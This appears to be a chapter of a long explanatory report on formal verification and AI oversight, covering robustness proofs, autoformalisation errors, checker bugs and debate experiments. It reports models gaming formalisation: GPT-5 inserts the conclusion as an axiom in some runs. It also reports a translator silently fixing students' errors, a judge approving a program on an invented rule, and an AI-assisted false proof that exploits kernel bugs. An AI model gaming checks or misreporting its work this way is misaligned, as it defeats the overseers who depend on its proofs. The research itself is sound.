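The rules for a booking agent can refer to customers and bookings because a database already represents them, whereas a camera supplies only pixels. Sanjit Seshia and co-authors discuss a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network identifies the objects ahead. To prove that the network recognises pedestrians, somebody would have to define which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. The researchers consider such a definition extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write, whatever kind of program does the recognising.

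A formal specification for recognising people in images would have to define a person in a way that includes someone half hidden by a van and excludes a life-size photograph of someone on the van's side. Anyone with a definition that a computer could apply to pixels could use it as the recogniser and would not need to train a network. Developers instead use labelled pictures, which give the right answer only for those pictures. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so no collection could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

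Researchers therefore usually verify a substitute called *local robustness*. This means that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. Let $f_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$ on image $x$, and let $c$ be the class with the highest score. The network is robust at $x$, for changes of size up to $\varepsilon$, if

$$f_c(x')>f_k(x')\quad\text{for every class } k\ne c \text{ and every image } x' \text{ with } \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

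Testing every such image is impossible. Each image in one standard set of small pictures has 3,072 values. If each value can go up or down by one level or stay the same, there are up to $3^{3072}$ images to test, a number with 1,466 digits.

A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output. Take a toy image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with brightness 0.5. Suppose the network's score for "pedestrian" exceeds its score for the only other class by

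$$m=0.5-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)-\max(0,\,x_2-x_1).$$

The network outputs "pedestrian" when $m$ is positive. If each pixel may change by up to 0.15, then $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and each of the two $\max$ terms lies between 0 and 0.3. If the verifier bounds the terms separately, it can prove only that $m$ is at least $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, which doesn't guarantee that $m$ is positive. It then splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second term is 0, and if $x_1<x_2$, the first term is 0. In both cases $m$ is at least 0.2, so the network outputs "pedestrian" for every allowed change. Large networks contain millions of terms like these, and each one that the verifier has to split can double the number of cases.

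An annual competition for tools that verify neural networks shows how far the tools have come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network in that year's round was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was still the largest a year later. The tools had six hours in total to settle 18 questions about it, some about changes to one pixel and others about changes to all of them. Vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, are harder to verify. The two in the benchmark devoted to them had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

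Hatfield-Dodds argued in 2024 that a model with a few billion parameters, small for a language model, is far beyond what verification tools can handle. He added that a proof about exact numbers is irrelevant to a model that runs on rounded ones. The competition ran into this rounding problem. Its earlier rules allowed for rounding, so one tool could in principle prove a property while another produced a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026 but say that borderline cases remain. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the main methods as applicable only to small networks, though it predicts that checks of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

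Robustness would remain a poor substitute for correct recognition even with larger verifiers. A network that answered "pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A proof that one of them is robust at a picture does not show that its answer is right, and it does not cover the next image the camera takes. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds that real disturbances come from rain, fog and people altering the scene, which can change many pixels by large amounts.

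Some networks do have useful specifications, because their inputs and outputs already have an exact meaning. One benchmark in the competition concerns networks that plan the operation of a power grid. The verifier checks how far a plan can depart from rules such as the requirement that the power entering each junction equal the power leaving it. Another benchmark concerns networks that predict where a record is in a database, and its specification limits how far the predicted position can be from the true one.

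Language models have no comparable general specification, but people can specify narrow properties of their answers. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a prompt has a property that a program can test, by following the model's possible answers word by word. If the answers explored so far include acceptable ones with a total probability of 60% and unacceptable ones with a total of 30%, the chance of an acceptable answer is between 60% and 70%. Exploring more answers narrows the range. The method requires a program that can recognise an acceptable answer, and the result applies only to that prompt.

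Seshia and co-authors suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car. The specification might require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, and engineers could work out from that requirement which recognition errors matter. But the proof would need a model of traffic. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, an accident may always be possible, and the proof fails. If the model includes only normal driving, it leaves out some of the drivers who cause accidents.

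### Proving a molecule harmless

Biology is harder to model than traffic. Tegmark and Omohundro list machines that make DNA to order as one application of provable safety. Hatfield-Dodds interprets their proposal as requiring proof that the DNA is safe for people, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what some human DNA does, and he thinks the proof would also require quantum chemistry calculations.

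Andrew Dickson made a similar case at greater length in August 2024, arguing that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate it inside a human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need an exact description of the body at the start. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes at the same detail.

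Scientists can often judge a virus dangerous without simulating anything on this scale. Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates, but these are not guarantees. He points out that engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They showed that certain programming faults could not occur, but proved nothing about the physical landing.

One reader replied that the proposal also contains a much narrower requirement, that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens. People can specify this, for example by requiring the machine to refuse any order that shares a run of 50 letters with a genome on the list. A short program could check this, and somebody could prove that the program works for every possible order. But the rule would allow a dangerous virus that nobody had listed. It would also allow a listed virus with every fiftieth letter changed,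 and some such changes might leave it just as dangerous.

Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove. Programmers can give the same reply to Rice's theorem. He added that engineering disciplines have formal models of their materials and rules for safe design, and that AI would soon make verified designs quick and inexpensive to produce. This is a good answer for software, chips and perhaps the DNA machine, but it doesn't help with the DNA's effects on the human body, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

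Omohundro also argued that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience. Another participant objected that engineers rarely derive their designs from those laws, and instead combine rules of thumb that hold in particular situations with measurements and large safety margins. So even if the laws are complete, a proof about a real machine would depend on approximations justified by experiment.

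A similar difficulty arises when everything involved is software. A programmer in the same discussion asked how to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The programmer can state exactly what their own program does, but to rule out harm elsewhere, they would need a description of every system it might contact, including faults nobody has found.

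Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and the proofs of that year support their prediction. Ladner and colleagues report that a verifier written with Claude over two months came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted that it would provide the physical models and measurements in time to be useful. AI's progress on mathematics and software is weak evidence about whether it will.

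Dickson also points out that even if a proof describes a machine perfectly, the buyer still has to know that the actual machine matches the description. He thinks this would take intensive and continuous inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering, which would reduce the need for inspection, provided the manufacturer built the detector as specified. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

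Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why than spend the same effort defending a world model. For DNA, the two approaches can work together, because asking what could go wrong can produce a list of dangerous pathogens, which a machine can then enforce.

### A sound study and an honest report

Researchers have tried to specify what makes a study sound, and the survey of agents by Dantas and colleagues is an example. They followed PRISMA, a standard set of requirements for systematic reviews, and fixed their search terms and selection criteria before they began. A program could check part of the result. They found 71 records in the main search and 18 in a supplementary one, removed 18 duplicates, and then rejected 24 after reading titles and abstracts and 9 after reading full texts:

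$$71+18-18-24-9=38.$$

Checking whether each of the 38 belonged in the survey would be much harder for a program. One author made the original selection. Later, he and two others applied the same written criteria to 37 records from a repeated search, and all three agreed on 32. All three also rejected three studies that the survey includes, so the first author had reversed three of his own decisions. The repeated search found ten relevant papers that the original search had missed.

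Dantas and colleagues disclose all this, and a specification could require every review to include such a check. It could not determine how much the missing papers matter, because that depends on which conclusion they bear on. Ten more papers are unlikely to overturn the finding that translation into logic is difficult. But Dantas and colleagues also conclude from their survey that no existing method combines five desirable features, and a single missing paper could refute that.

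Honesty in a report is similarly hard to specify. A program can confirm that every source exists and that every figure matches its source, but accurate figures can still mislead. "Our monitor blocks up to 94% of unsafe actions" would be a true summary of the customer-service experiment, but a buyer who read only that sentence would not suspect how few tasks ended both safely and correctly. A specification that ruled this out would have to require every fact that would change the reader's decision, and those facts vary because readers have different decisions to make.

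Advice depends on the recipient in the same way. *Science of Safe AI* notes that safety is less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots, and that any new patient may differ from those in the data. Parts of medical advice can still be specified, such as that a recommended dose is below a stated maximum or that two drugs are not a listed dangerous combination. But someone would have to ask a frail patient whether they would prefer a milder treatment.

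### What makes a task specifiable

These cases differ most in whether the task already comes in symbols with an agreed meaning. A payment of $16.80 and a flow of power along a line both have such meanings, because people defined them before anyone tried to prove anything about them. Pixels have exact values, but there is no agreed rule for which values show a pedestrian. The size of the system matters less. A restaurant's till involves far more rules than a picture of one person, but its owner can write them down.

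It is also easier to specify what a system does than what happens as a result. We can prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list, and that a till records every charge whose outcome is unconfirmed. Proving that the DNA is harmless would require a description of how bodies work, and proving that the customer gets the money back would require one of other companies' computers. The designer doesn't control these and may not understand them.

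Some gaps between a specification and what it is meant to capture can be closed by a person with the authority to decide what counts as correct. Dubray could decide that an overpayment is a tip and that losing track of an occasional charge in a crash is acceptable, which made the specification right by definition. Other gaps depend on facts that no owner can decide, such as whether a virus is harmless. A research field can agree on a checklist, but a study that satisfies it may still reach a false conclusion.

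A stricter rule works best in place of an exact definition when false alarms do little harm. A DNA company can send doubtful orders to an expert with only a day's delay. But a car can't brake for every shape that might be a person without endangering the traffic behind it, and an agent forbidden to act in any doubtful case will leave most of its work undone.

Designers can sometimes change a task so that more of it can be formally specified. An airline could require customers to log in before the agent starts and give the agent access only to that customer's bookings. The agent then could not invent an identity, and the airline could prove that the agent never opens anyone else's records. The airline would still lack a formal specification of what the customer meant by a request like "sort out my trip".

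## How verified results have gone wrong

A proof that passes its check can still mislead the people who rely on it. The formal statement may not match what they meant, the finished program may depend on parts that the proof does not cover, or the checker may have a bug. All three happened in 2026, but not equally often, and some are much easier to notice than others.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

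*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a mistake in a project to formalise results about prime numbers. An AI coding assistant translated an inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, quickly proved it. But the translation used whole-number division, which drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and $n^{3/2}$ became $n$. When $n$ is 10,000, the term should be a million, but in the Lean version it was 10,000. Terence Tao, a mathematician who reviews work for the project, had missed the mistake because Lean accepted the translation and it looked right. After someone pointed it out, the project corrected the statement, threw away the proof and started again.

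*Autoformalisation* is the use of AI to translate ordinary-language statements or proofs into a formal language. The *faithfulness* of a formal statement is how closely it matches what the person who asked for it meant. Lean cannot check faithfulness, because it processes only the translation.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the theorem that a continuous function $f$ reaches a largest value on any set $K$ of a certain kind, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.

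| Translation | What it says | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If $K$ is not empty, there is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | Yes |
| Leaves out a condition | There is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | Not if $K$ is empty |
| Swaps the order | For every $y$ in $K$, there is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y)\le f(x)$ | Yes, because $x$ can equal $y$ |

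Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed. An AI system that tried to prove the second would fail, which might alert someone to the missing condition. It would prove the third immediately, even though that version omits the claim about a largest value. Asking for a proof can therefore expose a translation that is too strong, but not one that is too weak.

Estimates of how often a verified proof proves the wrong statement vary widely. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) tested Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, on 823 problems from an analysis textbook. Aristotle gave complete proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were faithful to the original problems. At least 249 of its roughly 803 proofs must therefore have proved a statement that differed from the textbook's.

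One of the problems was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance an object of any whole-number weight in exactly one way, if weights can go in both pans. For example, an object of weight 5 together with the 1 and the 3 balances the 9. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that there is only one. In two other examples from the post, it proved some preliminary results but never stated the main theorem, an omission a reader would notice at once. The 67.3% therefore reflects obvious gaps as well as subtle ones. The figure also comes from someone promoting a rival system, which scored 97.4% in the same post.

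Aristotle did better in *Beyond Compilation*, an audit by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026). Lean accepted 53 of Aristotle's 59 translations of university-level statements as properly formed, and at least two of the three human reviewers judged 47 of those 53 (about 89%) faithful. The two tests used different problems, so both figures could be right, but Aristotle's usual error rate may be nearer a tenth than a third.

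Zhang and colleagues also built their own translation agent from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lean accepted its output for 198 of 227 statements, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198 were wrong. The agent could revise a statement whenever Lean reported an error. These revisions greatly increased the number of statements Lean accepted, but nearly half of the increase came from statements that failed the researchers' faithfulness test.

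*LeanSide* (2026) shows how such revisions can change the meaning. It describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged 2% of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct, but 18% when it was wrong. In one kind of case, a student made a small slip that left two matrices whose sizes did not allow them to be multiplied. Lean would not accept the step as written, so the system corrected it, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. This fault is particularly bad in a checking method because the translator removes the errors that the check is supposed to find.

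Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it accepted 83% of each model's translations. A closer review of the 54 translations that Lean accepted but GPT-5.2 rejected found only four real errors. GPT-5.2 had misjudged most of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that carried out this review, so it was partly reviewing its own translations, and some of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted may also be wrong. The statements also came from textbooks, and Lean's library already defines most of the concepts in a standard course, while a company's new specification has no such library to build on.

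### Correct answers to questions nobody meant to ask

A translation can match a problem's wording and still miss the intended question if the wording is wrong. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language and put forward 212. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. The graders found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant.

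These proofs were not formal. In the online discussion *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers points out that formalising the answers would help to separate the 137 from the 63. It would help much less in deciding whether the 63 had proved anything interesting.

Most of the 50 unintended answers arose because some technical terms have more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia had not been given the database's definitions. In other cases, the problem contained a copying error or lacked a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own version. Problem 75 appeared on the website exactly as Erdős had written it in a paper, and Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős's own wording was flawed, which nobody could have discovered by comparing the website with the paper.

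The 50 misread problems made up 7% of the 700 but 79% of the correct solutions. A mistake in the wording often makes a problem easy, and an AI system solves the easy problems. The same will happen whenever people give a prover a long list of statements and look only at its successes. Mistakes that are rare in the list can be common among the theorems it proves.

Much can depend on one clause in a problem's wording, as a Clay Mathematics Institute prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations shows. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Under the official wording, a proof that it does must assume that no outside force acts on the fluid, but a proof that the flow can break down may include a smooth outside force. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of a breakdown with such a force, as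 Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

This solved the prize problem as worded, but it did not settle whether a fluid can break down without an external force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that it can, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). A breakdown without a force also counts as a breakdown with a smooth force, because the force can be zero, but the reverse is not true. A proof checker can confirm both theorems, but it cannot determine which one a reader means when asking whether the equations break down.

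### Whether models choose convenient translations

All these mistakes could be accidental, but a model could also mistranslate a problem deliberately because the wrong version is easier to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion. A model had to turn the premises into Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion true, prove it false, or report that it could do neither. Lean would check the proof but not whether the axioms matched the premises, so a model could always get a proof accepted by adding its conclusion as an axiom.

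Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the axioms and the proof together. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. They ran each problem in both directions to detect models that would prove anything. The models succeeded in both directions on at most 11 of the 203 problems in one set and 11 of the 100 in the other, and some of those problems were themselves faulty. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

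The results were worse when a model had to finalise its translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, even though it was supposed to leave the translation alone. In more than half of those runs, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages would reveal these additions, and EasyProver, which freezes the statement before the proof begins, would block them.

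DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translations, but some were wrong from the start. In one problem, the premise was about a competitor winning at the place where an event was held, and the question was whether the competitor had won at the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that treating the two as the same "would make the theorem trivial", but it still translated them that way. Freezing the statement does not prevent such mistranslations, and the AI judge that Kim and colleagues used could not reliably detect them.

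This is reassuring about how these two models behaved on short problems, but it is weak evidence about reward hacking because nobody was training the models. If developers rewarded a model for every accepted proof, training could reinforce any mistranslation that made a proof easier, whether or not the model chose it for that reason.

### Failures outside the verified part

The *trusted base* of a verified program is everything its proof assumes to be correct. It includes the checker's kernel, the compiler, the hardware and the *runtime* (supporting code that handles jobs such as reserving memory).

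The main theorem about lean-zip, the compression library that AI converted to Lean, covers any data smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested the library by having a Claude agent attack it, with the theorems and documentation removed so that Claude would not give up on learning that the program was verified. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times over about 19 hours, mostly on automatically generated inputs, and wrote 48 attack files of its own.

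It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean released until then. It also found that a tiny file whose stated data size was enormous could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The ordinary `unzip` program handles the same file without a problem because it compares the stated size with the size of the file.

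Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, so their absence here is not all due to the theorems. The tests also checked mostly for crashes and memory faults, whereas the main theorem is about getting the right data back. Still, both bugs were outside the verified code. The post mentions a similar case from 2011, when researchers testing a partly verified compiler called CompCert found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but some in its unverified front end.

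The most detailed evidence comes from a dispute about cryptographic software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries maintained by the company Cryspen. Nine were in code without proofs and four were in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging app. GitLab's security notice *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) confirms that unverified code in libcrux produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures on some processors.

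Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that the company had never claimed to have verified everything and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he compares libcrux with HACL*, an older library he helped write. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source code, which a tool turns into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. It also has 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, usually when they ran the library on a type of computer the developers had not tested.

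Bhargavan also lists what even the verified parts do not guarantee. For example, Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is safe from timing attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out a secret key from how long the program takes to run. Programmers try to prevent these attacks by writing code that always takes the same time, but a compiler may rearrange the code and undo this.

Kobeissi's company answered within hours. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) points to three errors in the part of libcrux that handles ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers. One is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM compresses numbers to $d$ bits and later expands them with the formula

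$$\text{Decompress}_d(y)=\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Adding $2^{d-1}$ before dividing by $2^d$ makes the result round to the nearest whole number. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for a neighbouring function. With one bit, 0 should expand to 0 and 1 to 1,665, but the specification gave 832 and 2,496.

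Another specification left out a conversion step. Both specifications were wrong, but the running code was correct. The third error was in a lemma, a small theorem used in a larger proof. According to the lemma, certain numbers always fit in one bit, but they can be as large as 4,095, which takes twelve bits.

A proof checker should have caught all three errors. A correct program cannot meet a specification that requires different answers, and a false lemma has no valid proof. But according to Symbolic Software, the project's default settings skipped the relevant proofs, and none of its automated checks ever ran them. The documentation still listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Symbolic Software's account conflicts with Bhargavan's statement that every change to the library must pass verification again before the developers accept it.

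Whether there were bugs in "verified code" therefore depends on what "verified" means. If it means that a machine has checked the code's proofs, these three examples don't contradict Bhargavan's claim. But a customer who read the documentation would have thought the word covered more. The two companies were in an angry dispute by then, and Symbolic Software sells security audits, so its description of Cryspen's motives deserves caution. The errors, however, are specific enough for anyone to check. Cryspen has since fixed several flaws in the running code and, in a security notice published by GCVE (2026), credited Kobeissi with reporting some of them.

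Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure there. The projects differed in how well they managed these failures by running their proofs automatically and clearly documenting which parts of the code the proofs cover. Both steps take little work compared with writing the proofs.

### Bugs in the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that every whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with help from AI, and Lean accepted it.

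The disproof was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example on 28 July and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean would have rejected the code before it reached the kernel.

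The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, which should have guarded against a bug in Lean's kernel. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, and the disproof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

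Independent checkers still help, since a false proof has to get past all of them. If an accidental error had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each of two unrelated checkers, it would get past both about once in a million times. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who studies both programs and builds a proof to exploit their weaknesses. In its notes on the fix, Lean (2026) advises people who may receive deliberately false proofs to update both the kernel and nanoda. The developers also run a public site where anyone can submit a new kernel. According to Lean, when two kernels disagree about a proof, one of them has a bug.

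AI is making such bugs easier to find. Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it six days before Gopinathan's report. AI has also helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs that let them accept false theorems.

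The next main release of Lean, on 10 August, listed twelve repairs and improvements to the kernel. According to the Lean project, only two of these changes fixed bugs that could let a false proof past comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. One of those was the Collatz bug. So many repairs could mean that the kernel was less reliable than people had thought, but they also leave fewer bugs for a dishonest prover to use.

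### Which failures people notice

The kernel seems to fail least often. Triggering its known bugs required unusual code, and the published accounts of them mention no theorem proved in good faith that anyone had to withdraw. In mathematics, errors in the formal statement are much more common than kernel failures. In software, most known failures are in unverified code around the verified part. The two fields differ partly because a theorem in pure mathematics needs no archive reader or connecting code.

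However, counts of software bugs probably understate how often specifications are wrong. Users and testers notice when a program crashes or gives a wrong answer, but they never run the specification. The two wrong ML-KEM specifications went unnoticed for 18 months while the accompanying code worked correctly.

Kernel bugs are the easiest errors to demonstrate, because someone who finds one can usually make the checker accept an obvious contradiction, such as 0 = 1. No similar test exists for a statement that was formalised incorrectly, so a person has to read it and know what it was meant to express.

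Later work sometimes exposes a misstated result. Tao expected the mistake about $n^{3/2}$ to surface eventually, because the project needed the inequality for another proof, where the wrong version would not have worked. He therefore considered such mistakes self-correcting, provided the final theorems are stated correctly. No later proof in the project would expose an error in a final theorem, so its statement needs the most careful reading. AlphaProof proved the wrong inequality, but Tao notes that a person might have become suspicious because it was so easy to prove.

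Even for experts like Feng and colleagues, the longest part of the work was determining whether the correct solutions answered the intended question and whether someone had already published them. Kevin Barreto, a team member, says in the discussion with Asher that he pushed for formal proofs. The team decided against them because of the effort needed to check that each statement was right.

Proof checkers don't test whether a result is already known, so a correct proof of the intended statement can still be less of an achievement than it appears. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions Erdős problem 397, one of several for which GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs that Aristotle then formalised. The problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese mathematical olympiad team.

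Reviewers also disagree about whether a translation is correct. When Zhang and colleagues asked three people to judge Aristotle's translations, each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One disagreement was over a theorem about a function with a certain property. The Lean version did not state the property, because every object of the type it used has that property. Two reviewers rejected the translation as incomplete, and the third accepted it.

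The scrutiny a result receives depends on its subject. Experts were bound to examine a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but few people will look closely at a theorem about one company's billing software. Rerunning that theorem's proof on a repaired checker would reveal if it had relied on a kernel bug, but the proof would still pass if the theorem was a faulty translation of what the company wanted.

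## Whether debate leads judges to the right answer

The theorems about debate assume that a judge can answer small questions correctly. Only experiments can show whether real judges do, and whether real debaters lead them to the right questions. Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. The comparison tests whether having an opponent makes judges more accurate. Consultancy is close to how developers train models now, since whoever rates an answer usually hears no objections to it.

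### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Many of the early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and co-authors found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer. A year later, Julian Michael and co-authors found that debate between skilled humans beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. They did not find this advantage when GPT-4 played the debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors got good results with language models in a similar set-up, and judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and co-authors tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered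 alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the early gains came from finding evidence. Suppose the question is whether a character in the story knew about a letter. A consultant who has to argue that she didn't can quote a scene where she looks surprised. The judge can't turn to the later page where she admits she read the letter, but an opponent can quote that page. As in the 2018 experiment with pixels, the debaters supply evidence that the judge lacks. When the judge can already read everything, the opponent has to improve the judge's reasoning, which is harder.

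Consultancy was also easy to beat in some of these experiments. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that one AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The researchers told consultants to defend a wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge that trusted them this often would be right about half the time, whatever the arguments were.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to debate against itself. The judge's accuracy on the reading task rose by four percentage points, and training consultants did not produce a comparable gain. During training, the debaters came to use more evidence from the text, while the consultants used less. Most of the quotations in the consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first.

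### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems that the judge could see in full. A strong model wrote a program or solved a grid puzzle, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured examples. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model from the same company judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its own solution, so it did not have to argue for an answer it judged wrong.

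The researchers measured the judges by *macro-F1* because ordinary accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. They calculated a score for each of the two labels, "right" and "wrong", and averaged them. The score for a label is

$$F_1=\frac{2h}{2h+a+m},$$

where $h$ is the number of solutions that correctly received the label, $a$ the number that received it by mistake, and $m$ the number that should have received it but did not. Suppose 61 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 61%. Its score is 0.76 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

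The table shows how many percentage points higher the judges scored with debate than with consultancy. The mathematics results and the accuracy figures come from a later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

| Debater | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +10.9 |
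| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +15.5 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +6.4 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +3.4 | +1.5 |

On code and puzzles, debate clearly helped three pairs of models and had no detectable effect on the other two. Where it helped, the judges mainly approved fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting more right ones. This is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

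According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to check what the critic said instead of summarising it.

One of their examples illustrates both conditions. The task was to write a program that receives two numbers, $n$ and $s$, and builds a tree with $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample cases and one other easy case, then approved the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out that the sum can never be less than $2n-1$, which is the total when every other point hangs directly from the top one. The judge then tried a case that neither debater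 had worked through, with $n=3$ and $s=3$. The smallest possible sum for three points is $3+1+1=5$, so the program should have rejected the request. It didn't, and the judge correctly failed the program.

In another debate, a program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input was 0. The critic named this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. No such rule existed, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

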